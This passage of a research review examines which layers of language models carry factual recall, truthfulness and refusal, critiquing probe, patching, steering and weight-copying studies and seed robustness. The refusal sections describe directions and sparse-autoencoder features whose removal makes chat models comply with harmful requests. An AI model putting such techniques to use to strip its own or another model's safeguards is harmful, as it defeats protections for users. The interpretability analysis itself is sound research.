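In GPT-2 small, the layer 0 MLP had the highest score, 0.181, followed by layer 9 attention with 0.044. Three standard importance measures ranked the layer 0 MLP between 9th and 13th of 24. But this MLP does not seem to carry the fact. Its score fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when the other prompt was the same kind of question about a different subject, but was still 0.172 when it was a different kind of question about the same subject. At this token, layer 0 mainly carries the kind of question, such as who owns something. Layer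 9 attention showed the opposite pattern, which fits the idea that later attention brings information about the subject to the end of the prompt.

The size of the effect also depends on which facts are in the sample. The layer 0 MLP scored 0.93 for facts about ownership but 0.10 or less for half of the 22 kinds of fact. A dataset with a different mix could give quite a different average.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attention part of layer 0 scored highest. Zeroing its output did much more damage than replacing it with another prompt's output, so by the rule that Guo and colleagues use, the computation needs this part but the part does not carry content. Its high score therefore does not clearly support Choe and colleagues. The MLP part of layer 0 stayed in the top three, and its ratio of replacement damage to zeroing damage, 5.37, was the highest of any part in either model.

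Guo and colleagues describe their finding as stable across three "seeds" of GPT-2 small and two of Qwen. These seeds changed how they sampled prompts and matched them with replacements, and they describe no retrained models. They write in the main text that the top three parts were identical across the GPT-2 seeds, but report in an appendix that only the first was the same and that the second and third varied. This is evidence that the top-ranked part does not depend on one particular matching of prompts, but it does not show whether a GPT-2 trained from a new pretraining seed would have the same profile.

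## Truthfulness and the layer where a truth probe works best

Like the claim about syntax, the claim that truthfulness is clearest in a model's middle layers rests mostly on probes. In studies of 32-layer models, the reported best layer for detecting it ranges from 12 to 28. At least part of this spread comes from differences in the statements used, because a layer that perfectly separates true from false statements in one set can rank false statements above true ones in another.

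### How to find a truth direction

A truth direction is a direction in activation space along which true statements score higher than false ones. To find one, a researcher writes true and false statements of the same form, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", runs them through the model, and saves the residual stream activations at one layer. These are usually taken at the closing full stop, where the model has processed the whole statement. The simplest truth direction is the mean activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. To score a new statement, the researcher subtracts the mean activation of the training data from the statement's activation, then takes the dot product with the truth direction.

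Logistic regression, the common alternative to the difference in means, can give a misleading direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth* that if the statements also vary in an unrelated feature whose direction is not at right angles to truth, logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the interference. They compared the two methods by adding each direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and scoring the effect from 0, meaning no effect, to 1, meaning that the model treats false statements as true. In Llama-2-13B, with directions from statements about cities and their negations, the difference in means scored 0.85 and logistic regression 0.33, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

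Tracking truth may help a model predict text. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, point out that a correction is more likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" than to follow a true sentence. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy transformer on data in which true statements appear with other true ones and false statements with other false ones. The network first memorized individual facts and only later developed a truth direction. A truth direction therefore does not require a deep network, at least in a toy setting.

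### Four early choices of layer

Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on activations from each of five layers (16, 20, 24, 28 and the last) and tested it on topics left out of the training data. In OPT-6.7B, layer 20 gave the highest average accuracy, 71.0%, compared with 68.9% for layer 24. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy was highest at layer 16, at 83.0%, and fell steadily to 71.1% at the last layer. Layer 16 was the earliest they tried, so accuracy may peak at an earlier layer.

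Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a separate probe on each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 attention heads to tell true from false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The best head, in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy on validation data, and they concluded that the model processes information about truth mostly in early to middle layers. A probe on all the heads together reached only 84.4%.

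Marks and Tegmark chose their layer by activation patching. They gave Llama-2-13B two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced one activation at a time with its value from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacing activations at the end of the statement pushed the answer from "false" towards "true" in a run of layers, and they took their truth directions from the last of these, layer 15. They report that their plots looked much the same across a wide range of middle layers, so layer 15 is the end of a band of layers rather than a peak.

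In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) studied layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, which they chose by a ratio of variances. They found that reliably separating true from false statements takes two directions.

| Study | Model | Layer | How they chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | OPT-6.7B | 20 of 32 | Best of five layers on new topics |
| Azaria and Mitchell | Llama-2-7B | 16 of 32 | Best of five layers on new topics |
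| Li and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 14 of 32 | Layer of the best of 1,024 heads |
| Marks and Tegmark | Llama-2-13B | 15 of 40 | Activation patching |
| Bürger and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 12 of 32 | Variance ratio |

A 2023 result already suggested that the best layer depends on the data. When Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifiers on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B itself had written, the best layer moved from 20 to 28. Layer 28 reached 63.6% accuracy and layer 20 reached 60.3%, a gap of about eight sentences. They call the difference statistically significant and say they have no good guess about its cause. Their test seems to compare 14 retrained classifiers per layer, which accounts for variation from the classifier's seed but not from the choice of sentences.

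### Near perfect on one dataset, backwards on the next

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give much stronger evidence of dataset dependence. They trained linear probes on nine tasks of increasing difficulty, at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Each probe was trained and tested on statements from the same task.

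| Task | Example | Where the probe works |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | "The city of Paris is in France." | Near perfect from layer 4 |
| Negated facts | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | Near perfect in early to middle layers |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Near perfect in early to middle layers |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of Paris and Marseille are in France | Near perfect in early to middle layers |
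| Counting over five or six cities | Exactly 2 of five listed cities are in Germany | Late layers, and less accurate |
| Arithmetic with one to three operations | "37 + 15 = 52." | Much later than simple facts |

Poulis and colleagues then tested each layer's probe for simple facts on negated facts at the same layer. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probe's AUROC was close to 0, so it ranked almost every false negated statement above almost every true one. In the middle layers, the probe ranked negated facts correctly too.

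The early probes have probably learned whether the city and the country belong together. Let a be +1 if the city is in the named country and −1 if it is not. Let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a statement with "not". The truth value t, which is +1 or −1, is then

t = a × p

For simple facts, p is always +1, so a and t are identical, and testing more simple facts cannot separate them. For negated facts, p is always −1, so a and t are opposites. A probe that measures a will therefore score 1 on simple facts and 0 on negated ones.

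Early probes capture truth multiplied by polarity, meaning whether the statement is plain or negated. For these statements, that product is the association between city and country. Poulis and colleagues say that early probes mainly capture polarity, but taken literally this cannot be right, because a probe for polarity alone would give every plain statement the same score, true or false.

A little algebra shows why the ranking flips with depth. Suppose the activation at some layer contains a truth part g and an association part q:

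h = average + t × g + a × q + noise

The difference in means is then 2(g + q) for simple facts and 2(g − q) for negated facts. The dot product of these two directions is

4 × (|g|² − |q|²)

If the association part is longer than the truth part, the product is negative and a probe for simple facts ranks negated facts backwards. If the parts are equally long, the directions are at right angles and the probe performs at chance on negated facts. If the truth part is longer, the probe works on both simple and negated facts.

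Estimates by Poulis and colleagues fit this account. At layer 7, the association part explains about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the truth part about 0.1. At layer 12 they explain about 0.33 each, and by layer 16 the truth part explains more. Bürger and colleagues also found their two directions at layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-direction structure belongs to a transitional stage and is not a universal property of truth in language models.

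Marks and Tegmark had already seen the same sequence in a different model, Llama-2-13B. The directions for city statements and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

A high score on a probe's own dataset therefore cannot determine which layer to choose. On simple facts, all the layers from 4 onwards score almost the same, but the probes at layers 4 to 10 measure the wrong thing. Neither the three-way split described earlier nor more simple facts would reveal this, because the early probes are nearly perfect on new simple facts too. The researcher needs a second dataset in which the likely shortcut gives wrong answers. Ranking each layer by the lower of its scores on the two datasets would rule out layers 4 to 10.

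Researchers still often choose the layer on one kind of data. *LUMOS* (2026) uses the layer with the highest AUROC on a held-out development set. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tried six layers, picked the best one on each dataset's original statements, and reused it for altered versions. Some of any drop in accuracy on the altered versions could therefore come from the choice of layer. However, the earliest layer tried was layer 16, which makes a complete reversal less likely.

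### Choosing a layer by its variance ratio

Another way to choose a layer does not train a probe at all. It compares how far apart the true and false statements are with how spread out each group is:

R(l) = (|μ(true) − μ|² + |μ(false) − μ|²) / (variance of true + variance of false)

Here μ(true) and μ(false) are the average activations for true and false statements at layer l, and μ is the average activation for all statements. The numerator is the between-class variance, and the denominator is the within-class variance. If the two groups' averages were +1 and −1 on a single axis and each group had a variance of 4, the ratio would be (1 + 1) / (4 + 4) = 0.25.

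Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, computed the ratio at every layer for six topics, such as cities, inventors and chemical elements. The ratio peaked at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, counting from 0, and at layer 33 in the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B. In Llama-2-7B, only the Spanish translations produced a clear peak.

Bao and colleagues combined plain statements, negations, and statements joined by "and" or "or" when they computed each topic's ratio. This is a safeguard because, in an equal mix of plain and negated statements, the association part cancels out of both groups' averages and so cannot raise an early layer's ratio.

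But the ratio is higher at layers where truth makes up a larger share of all variation, and a probe is not always most accurate at those layers. Poulis and colleagues report that at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the truth direction accounts for 17% of the variance among simple facts and only 1% among one-step sums. The direction still visibly separates correct sums from incorrect ones. In Llama-2-7B, the ratio is nearly flat for most topics, yet Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on layer 16 that were 83% accurate.

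The layer where the ratio peaks also depends on the dataset. When Poulis and colleagues computed the ratio for their own nine tasks, the peak layer varied by task.

### How far the layer 12 directions transfer

Bao and colleagues first checked that the truth direction comes from training. On statements about animals, probes at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 1.0, and probes on the same network with random weights scored between 0.50 and 0.58.

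Bao and colleagues then trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, using one layer per model. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a very low bar. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. They conclude that only more capable models represent truth consistently.

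The choice of layer may also explain the middling result in Llama-3.1-8B. Layer 12 is close to the point where the truth and association parts are equally strong, so transfer to negated statements should be near chance there, with some topics just above 0.5 and others just below. Poulis and colleagues found good transfer to negated facts at layer 25 of the chat version, although they tested only statements about cities. Testing every layer on all six topics would show how much of the difference between models is due to capability.

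For the other tests, Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain and negated statements together. In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes passed the 0.5 threshold on all six topics for statements joined by "and" or "or", though on three topics they did noticeably worse with "or" than with "and".

The probes also transferred to question answering, with a modest practical gain. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 model answers to each trivia question in the TriviaQA dataset, and 55.3% of the answers were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right. It therefore kept about 93% of the right answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones.

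On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, probes trained on simple statements generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. This is good evidence that probes transfer from simple statements to exam questions. It may also mean that layer 12, which the researchers picked using factual statements, is a poor layer for detecting whether an exam answer is right.

### Do successful edits show where truthfulness is?

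Li and colleagues also used their probes to steer the model. As it wrote its answers, they shifted the outputs of the heads whose probes were most accurate along each head's difference in means. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions, this raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used the same model and questions to test whether this improvement shows that truthfulness is located in those heads.

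With the original steering method, the 16 heads with the best probes did far better than 16 randomly drawn sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. But this comparison is biased against the random heads. The same activations determine both how well a head's probe scores and which vector the method adds to it, so a head with a poor probe may also get a poor steering vector.

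Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each location. They paired a truthful answer y⁺ with a false answer y⁻ to the same question and trained the edit to minimize

[log(P(y⁺) / P₀(y⁺)) − log(P(y⁻) / P₀(y⁻)) − 1/(2τ)]²

P₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to an answer, and P is the probability after the edit. Training raises the odds of the truthful answer against the false one up to a target set by τ, which keeps the edit from growing without limit. With τ = 0.1, the target is a log-odds increase of 5, so the odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 150.

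To confine the edit to certain heads, they gave it this form:

change to the residual stream = (a · o) × W b

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer, and W is the matrix that maps those outputs into the residual stream. The edit adds the vector b, which is zero except at the chosen heads. The dot product a · o sets the strength of the edit for each input, whereas the original steering method used a fixed strength. Training finds the best a and b.

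Applying these edits to only the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as editing every head in the model, but the random sets often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the result of editing all the heads, though none of the five had an accurate probe. If those 24 heads are typical, between about 70 and 430 of the model's 1,024 heads would each do equally well alone.

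They conclude that a successful edit gives "little to no evidence" that its location encodes the behaviour. This follows from the comparison with random heads and agrees with what Hase and colleagues found for facts. Every head writes into the same residual stream, so later layers can respond to a well-chosen vector no matter which head adds it.

Truthfulness may still have a location despite this result. Wang and Veitch trained on 6,560 pairs of answers, enough to make a head write something it never wrote before. Their edits are also only partly local, because b is limited to the chosen heads but a can draw on every head in the layer. An edit to a random head may therefore use information from a better head in the same layer. The heads with the best probes also kept a slight advantage when the researchers scored the model on multiple-choice answers.

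Marks and Tegmark computed a direction from text that was neither true nor false, by taking the difference in means between passages that ended in a likely word and passages that ended in an unlikely one. Adding this direction to Llama-2-13B still moved false statements 0.70 of the way towards "true". Successful steering therefore does not show that a direction represents truth, just as it does not show that a head stores it.

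### Which layers remain

For simple facts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a truth direction that also handles negation appears around layers 12 to 16. After that, probes from different layers point in increasingly similar directions. It is therefore fair to say that truth becomes reliably readable in this model's middle layers, but this does not show that readability peaks there. The decline that Azaria and Mitchell measured in Llama-2-7B suggests that truth can become harder to read again towards the end of some models.

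Truth probes for arithmetic work better at later layers. At layer 12, a probe trained on one-step sums has an AUROC of only about 0.65 on those sums. At layer 25, a probe trained on the same sums also works on simple, negated and joined facts, with an average AUROC of 0.96. Facts and easy sums may therefore share a truth direction, but a researcher who looked only at layer 12 would miss it.

Even layer 25 does not give a direction that works for every task. A probe trained on counting over two cities scores 0.57 on counting over five, while a probe trained on five reaches 0.82. Poulis and colleagues found that performance already drops with three cities. With two, the model can check each city separately and does not need to count.

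They did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so a low score could mean the model cannot work out the count or the sum. In that case, no layer would contain the answer. The harder statements are also longer, and length could affect the probes independently of difficulty.

The prompt also matters. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple, negated and joined facts, the truth directions found with this prompt were almost at right angles to those found without it. Much of this change seems to come from the word "Answer", because the question alone left the directions close to the originals. An unrelated sentence followed by "Answer:" also changed the directions, but unlike the question, it did not improve transfer from arithmetic to facts. Anyone monitoring a chat model's answers should therefore choose the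 layer using the same prompt format and kinds of claims that the probe will be used on.

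## Which layers carry refusal in chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that, in each chat model they studied, one direction in activation space largely controls whether the model refuses a harmful request. Papers that use such a direction normally name one layer for it, which they choose by a search. Later studies have split refusal into parts that appear at different tokens and layers.

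### A direction that wins a search

A refusal direction is usually a difference in means, taken from the residual stream at token position i and layer l:

r(i, l) = average over harmful requests − average over harmless requests

Each combination of token position and layer gives a different candidate direction. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) uses every layer and the last five tokens of the prompt, which are part of the chat format and come after the user's words. This gives 160 candidates in a 32-layer model and 400 in an 80-layer model.

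The rule for choosing among candidates varies. Arditi and colleagues scored each candidate by how strongly it affects whether the model refuses, and discarded those that disturbed the model's answers to harmless requests. Siu and colleagues compared internal activations instead of the words of the reply. They also describe an older method that considers only the last token and leaves the choice of layer to the researcher's judgement.

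Both automatic searches are designed to avoid directions close to the output, which may represent only the opening words of a refusal. Siu and colleagues exclude late layers outright. If late layers are rare among published refusal layers, this may reflect the search rules more than the models.

Siu and colleagues report results on different requests from the ones they used to choose layers, so that choice doesn't inflate the results. They also checked the choice itself by repeating the search with prompts that included an instruction to refuse everything. With one of their two steering methods, the search picked the same layers as before in all six models. This is a limited test of stability, because the underlying requests and the candidate directions stayed the same.

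When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, researchers can also compute a refusal direction from that reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) computes directions from the tokens at the end of the prompt and from the whole reasoning trace, at layers from early to late. Two "refusal directions" from the same layer can therefore come from different tokens.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

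Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the difference in mean activations between the two reflects both the model's assessment of the request and its preparation to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated these by studying harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

The forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* compares activations at two positions a few tokens apart. The activations grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the user's request, but by whether the model was about to refuse at the last token of the whole prompt. At that later position, harmful requests that the model accepted fell among the accepted harmless ones.

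The researchers then appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless requests and asked the model to reply "No" or "Certainly". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

A commenter on the post objected that "No" is an answer to the question rather than a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making typical refusal words more likely. The objection makes it less clear what the "refusal" direction represents, but it does not undermine the separation, because the two directions still had different effects on the same question.

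If a scan compares harmful with harmless requests, the peak it finds may be for harmfulness rather than refusal. Including harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses helps to distinguish the two, and so does stating the token position. *HARC* (2026), a method for safety training, extends the distinction to tokens in the model's response, which adds more positions to scan.

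### Two components in Gemma-2-9B-IT

Refusals also differ by subject. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared refusals of requests for harmful content with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", in the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B-IT. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

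For each kind, they switched off the features most associated with it at one layer, and another model scored how fully the replies complied, from 0 to 5. The table shows the average rise in that score, which indicates how much those features had contributed to refusal.

| Layer | Harmful content | Questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 31 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

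Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the self-reference component already acts at layer 9, while the harmful-content component emerges at layer 20. The evidence is better for the harmful-content component, whose 95% interval at layer 20 runs from 0.30 to 1.50. But they tested no layer between 9 and 20, so this component could emerge anywhere in that range.

The self-reference result is much weaker. Its interval at layer 20 runs from −0.15 to 0.55, which includes zero. At layer 9, outright refusals fell from 12 to 9 out of 20, so the evidence for the early start is a difference of about three replies.

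The result also depends on how refusal is measured. At layer 20, switching off the self-reference features mostly turned outright refusals into softer deflections, which barely changes a compliance score. By a second measure, based on the wording of the reply, the self-reference component is the stronger one at that layer. Switching it off reduced refusals by 65 percentage points, compared with 45 for the harmful-content component.

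Steering also has limits in this model. When Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-content direction at layer 20 while asking the model about itself, it kept refusing but used terms such as "harmful" and "illegal" about four times as often. Only layer 20, the earliest of the four they tried, produced coherent text at every strength. The best layer in the smaller Gemma-2-2B-IT was also the earliest they tried, so an even earlier layer might work better in both models.

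*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) had already split refusal into eleven categories. It also examined layers 9, 20 and 31 and used sparse autoencoders from the same published collection. These layers recur because the studies share a tool, so their recurrence is not evidence that refusal is concentrated there.

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared mistaken refusals of safe requests with justified refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The directions for the two overlapped only partially, with a cosine similarity of 0.41 at layer 17 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). A probe could tell the two kinds of refusal apart almost perfectly from layer 1. The researchers warn that the prompts came from different datasets and that the probe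 may have picked up their wording, although their abstract presents early separation as a finding.

There is no single refusal layer because a refusal involves several steps. In Gemma, the harmful-content features at layer 9 mostly concern subjects such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, while those at layer 31 concern apologies and warnings. A probe trained to distinguish refused requests from answered ones could succeed at either layer, by detecting the topic at layer 9 or the coming apology at layer 31.

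### Moving refusal by moving weights

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for refusal in the weights. They used two pairs of models, one based on Qwen2 (28 layers) and the other on Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers). Each pair has a safety-trained model and a counterpart with the same architecture but without that training. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into its counterpart and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. They tested up to 30 requests from each of three benchmarks, using only requests that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered.

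Copying all the MLP weights transferred far more refusal than copying all the attention weights. On a larger set of 100 requests for the Qwen-based pair, the refusal counts were 61 and 8, respectively. Size may explain part of this difference, because these architectures have roughly four to seven times as many MLP weights as attention weights, and the study does not compare equal numbers of weights.

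The researchers then copied MLP weights four layers at a time. They used a greedy search, which starts with the best block and keeps adding the next best. The search chose layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) first for all six combinations of model pair and benchmark. The table gives the number of refusals out of 30.

| Pair | Benchmark | Layers 8–11 | Best other block | All MLP weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
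| Qwen-based | TwinPrompt | 7 | 6 | 19 |
| Qwen-based | SGXSTest | 3 | 3 (four blocks) | 17 |
| Qwen-based | AdvBench | 10 | 9 | 27 |
| Llama-based | TwinPrompt | 2 | 1 | 21 |
| Llama-based | SGXSTest | 0 | 0 (all blocks) | 4 |
| Llama-based | AdvBench | 1 | 0 | 17 |

Layers 8 to 11 never lead by more than one refusal, and they won the two ties under a rule that counted safe replies other than explicit refusals. Zong and colleagues chose and scored the blocks on the same requests. They also sampled the replies with some randomness and reported only one count per hybrid, so a second run could change the winner.

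The set of 100 requests is a fairer test because the researchers had already singled out layers 8 to 11. Those layers again produced the most refusals, 13, but layers 20 to 23 produced 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers ran this test only on the Qwen-based pair.

The agreement across searches is still some evidence for layers 8 to 11. If six searches each picked one of seven or eight blocks independently and at random, all six would pick the same block about once in 25,000 tries. These searches are not independent, since each pair of models was used in three of them, but layers 8 to 11 may well be slightly better than the average block.

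That does not show that refusal is concentrated there. In the Qwen-based pair, the seven blocks separately produced 89 refusals. Layers 8 to 11 produced 20 of them, or 22%, compared with 14% for an even split. In the Llama-based pair, no single block produced more than two refusals on TwinPrompt, but all the blocks together produced 21, so refusal in that pair seems to depend on several blocks working together.

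The two pairs also differ when attention and MLP weights are copied together for half the network at a time. In the Llama-based pair, copying the first half gave 18, 2 and 10 refusals on the three benchmarks, and copying the second half gave 0, 2 and 0. In the Qwen-based pair, the second half did at least as well as the first on every benchmark, with 44 to 24 on the larger set.

Copying weights locates the changes from safety training that carry over, while probing activations finds where refusal can be read. If the model could already recognize harmful requests before that training, both models in the pair have this ability and copying weights will not locate it. Whatever layers 8 to 11 add to the residual stream can stay there, so a probe may read refusal best at layer 22 even if the most important weights are much earlier.

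### Refusing for lack of knowledge and for safety

A model may also refuse because it cannot know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these refusals with safety refusals, using 213 sets of four matched prompts. One prompt in a set might ask for a fictional person's phone number, and another for a real private person's. The other two are close variants that the model should answer. The researchers tested a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, plus a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept only the sets on which all six models behaved as intended.

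The difference-in-means directions for knowledge-based and safety-based refusals, computed separately at every layer, grew more similar through the early layers. Their cosine similarity peaked between a quarter and halfway through the network, at 0.70 to 0.79 across the six models, and stayed high afterwards. The layer where the two directions are most alike need not be the layer where refusal is easiest to detect or the layer that determines whether the model refuses.

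Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part, of length 0.92 to 0.95, and a part specific to its type, of length 0.32 to 0.39. These figures add nothing to the cosine similarity c, because for two directions of length 1 they follow from it:

shared part = √((1 + c) / 2), specific part = √((1 − c) / 2)

Even two directions at right angles would have a shared part of 0.71 by this measure, so 0.92 is less impressive than it sounds.

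The researchers then took the knowledge-specific part at the last layer and measured how far each type of refusal moved the activations along it at earlier layers. The movement stayed near zero for both types through most of the network, and the two separated sharply in the final layers. The researchers therefore propose that the model first computes whether to refuse and later computes the reason for refusing.

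Two other results suggest that the types differ earlier. Probes could distinguish them to some extent at every layer. From the early layers on, a probe trained on safety-based refusals also worked better on knowledge-based ones than the reverse, with accuracies of 0.81 to 0.86 versus 0.58 to 0.63 at the peak layer. The late separation may partly reflect vector length, since residual-stream vectors usually grow longer with depth and the measurement does not adjust for this. Other reference layers gave a similar pattern, but changing the reference layer does not correct for differences in length.

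The researchers steered the models only at the peak layer, so the profile shows how similar the directions are at each depth, but not which layers the models use to decide.

### The best probe or a confirmed layer

Researchers commonly choose the layer with the highest probe score. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *EmoRSS* to reduce mistaken refusals of harmless requests that contain emotional language. Their probes for refusal scored highest at layer 22 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 25 in Qwen3-8B.

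For the same Llama model, Maskey and colleagues scored each layer by the gap between the average projections of refused and answered requests onto the refusal direction. The score peaked at layers 11 and 17, and they used layer 11. When the refusal direction is a difference in means, the gap equals the distance between the two groups' means and ignores how much each group varies. A probe's AUROC accounts for that variation, so the two scores can easily peak at different layers.

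| Study | Model | Layers | What peaks there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maskey and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11 and 17 | Distance between average activations |
| Miao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22 | Probe AUROC |
| Zong and colleagues | Safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B | 8–11 | Refusals transferred by MLP weights |

Miao and colleagues tested their choice of layer by applying the same intervention at an adjacent one. In Llama, the intervention cut the rate of mistaken refusals from 21.4% to 7.3% at the chosen layer and to 7.8% at its neighbour, a difference of one request. In Qwen, the gap was larger, with rates of 7.3% and 13.0%. However, the researchers had set the intervention's strength for the chosen layer, which puts its neighbour at a disadvantage.

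Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, chose a layer more carefully in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-VL-27B. They looked for pairs of prompts with similar content where the model refused one and answered the other, and found seven in two development sets. When they copied activations between the two prompts at layers 51 to 55, the model's decision changed accordingly in all seven pairs at every layer. They chose layer 52 by a tie-break rule fixed beforehand, and copying activations there also changed the decision in all seven pairs from a third set.

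The third set confirms that layer 52 works, but seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 65%. Xu and colleagues did not test the neighbouring layers on that set, so it gives no evidence that layer 52 is better than layer 51 or 53. They do not claim that it is, and they say that other layers may also be effective.

A later scan of all 64 layers copied activations at only the last two tokens and measured what share of the difference in the model's first-word preference this removed. The effect was near zero up to layer 24, reached 13% at layer 33, and levelled off at 87% to 89% from layers 51 to 60. At the last layer it was 100% by construction, because those activations directly determine the first word. Picking the highest point of this scan would therefore always select the last layer.

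A difference-in-means direction predicted refusal with an AUROC above 0.95 at layer 31, about twenty layers before the copying effect levelled off. Part of this delay is expected because, after an early copy, later layers can still draw on the unchanged tokens earlier in the prompt.

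## Whether peak layers survive a new seed or a new checkpoint

A seed is a number that determines the random choices in a computation. A study of layers involves random choices at four stages, so "stable across seeds" can mean four different things.

| Seed | What a new one changes | What agreement across seeds supports |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which examples train and test the probe | The result does not depend on one sample |
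| Probe | The probe's starting weights | Training the probe gives consistent results |
| Fine-tuning | The order of the data in later training, or the starting weights of added parts | Later training gives consistent results from one base model |
| Pretraining | The language model's initial weights, the order of its data, or both | The location follows from the training recipe |

The only way to tell whether a concept's location follows from the architecture, data and settings, or is an accident of one trained model, is to pretrain the model again with new seeds. This takes far more compute than other tests, so most studies vary something else.

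### What the cheaper seeds leave untested

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) probes 11 language models for whether their answers are correct. The three seeds in its "Seed Robustness" appendix section control the train/test split, the grouping of questions, and the sampling of answers for a rival method. The standard deviation of the probes' AUROC across seeds was below 0.02 in 10 of the 11 models, which is good evidence that the scores do not depend on one split. But every seed uses the same trained models, so the result doesn't show whether the scores would hold if Llama or Qwen were retrained.

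Lu and colleagues retrained their syntax probes with three seeds and found a standard deviation of at most 0.064, or about three of their 48 sentences. They accurately describe this as a check on variation in probe training. The 20 seeds Niu and colleagues used for BERT were also probe seeds. Guo and colleagues' "seeds" for GPT-2 small changed only the prompts, and the four seeds in *Refit the Probe* were fine-tuning seeds.

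A result can be consistent across seeds for the system trained on top of a language model and still vary widely between pretraining runs. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced 25 BERT models pretrained with the same recipe but different seeds. The researchers trained five coreference systems on each BERT and measured their gender bias. The average score per BERT was 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.11 between BERTs. If pretraining made no difference, averages of five systems would vary by only about 0.05. Retraining the coreference system many times on a single BERT would have revealed little of this variation. The study measured gender bias rather than peak layers, but the same design would work for peak layers.

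### Nine copies of a six-layer model

The main resource for text-generating models is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It contains nine newly trained copies of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with each copy saved at 154 points during training.

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used the nine copies of the smallest model to study ambiguous words such as "lamb", which means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between the model's vectors for the two uses, and how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings are. They also looked for the attention head that attends most strongly from "lamb" to the word that shows which meaning is intended.

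In the original model, that head is in layer 3 of 6. On average, it gives 76% of its attention to the deciding word, 3.7 standard deviations above the mean for the model's heads, so it clearly stands out. Disabling it together with another layer 3 head removed about 21 percentage points more of the model's score than disabling two other heads in the same layer.

All nine copies developed the ability in much the same way, with the largest changes in attention between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The location was less consistent. The strongest head was in layer 3 in roughly half of the copies and in layer 4 in the rest, a difference of one-sixth of the model's depth. With a split of five to four, two copies picked at random would agree on the layer 44% of the time. That is well above the 17% expected if all six layers were equally likely, but too low to treat "layer 3" as a property of the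 training recipe.

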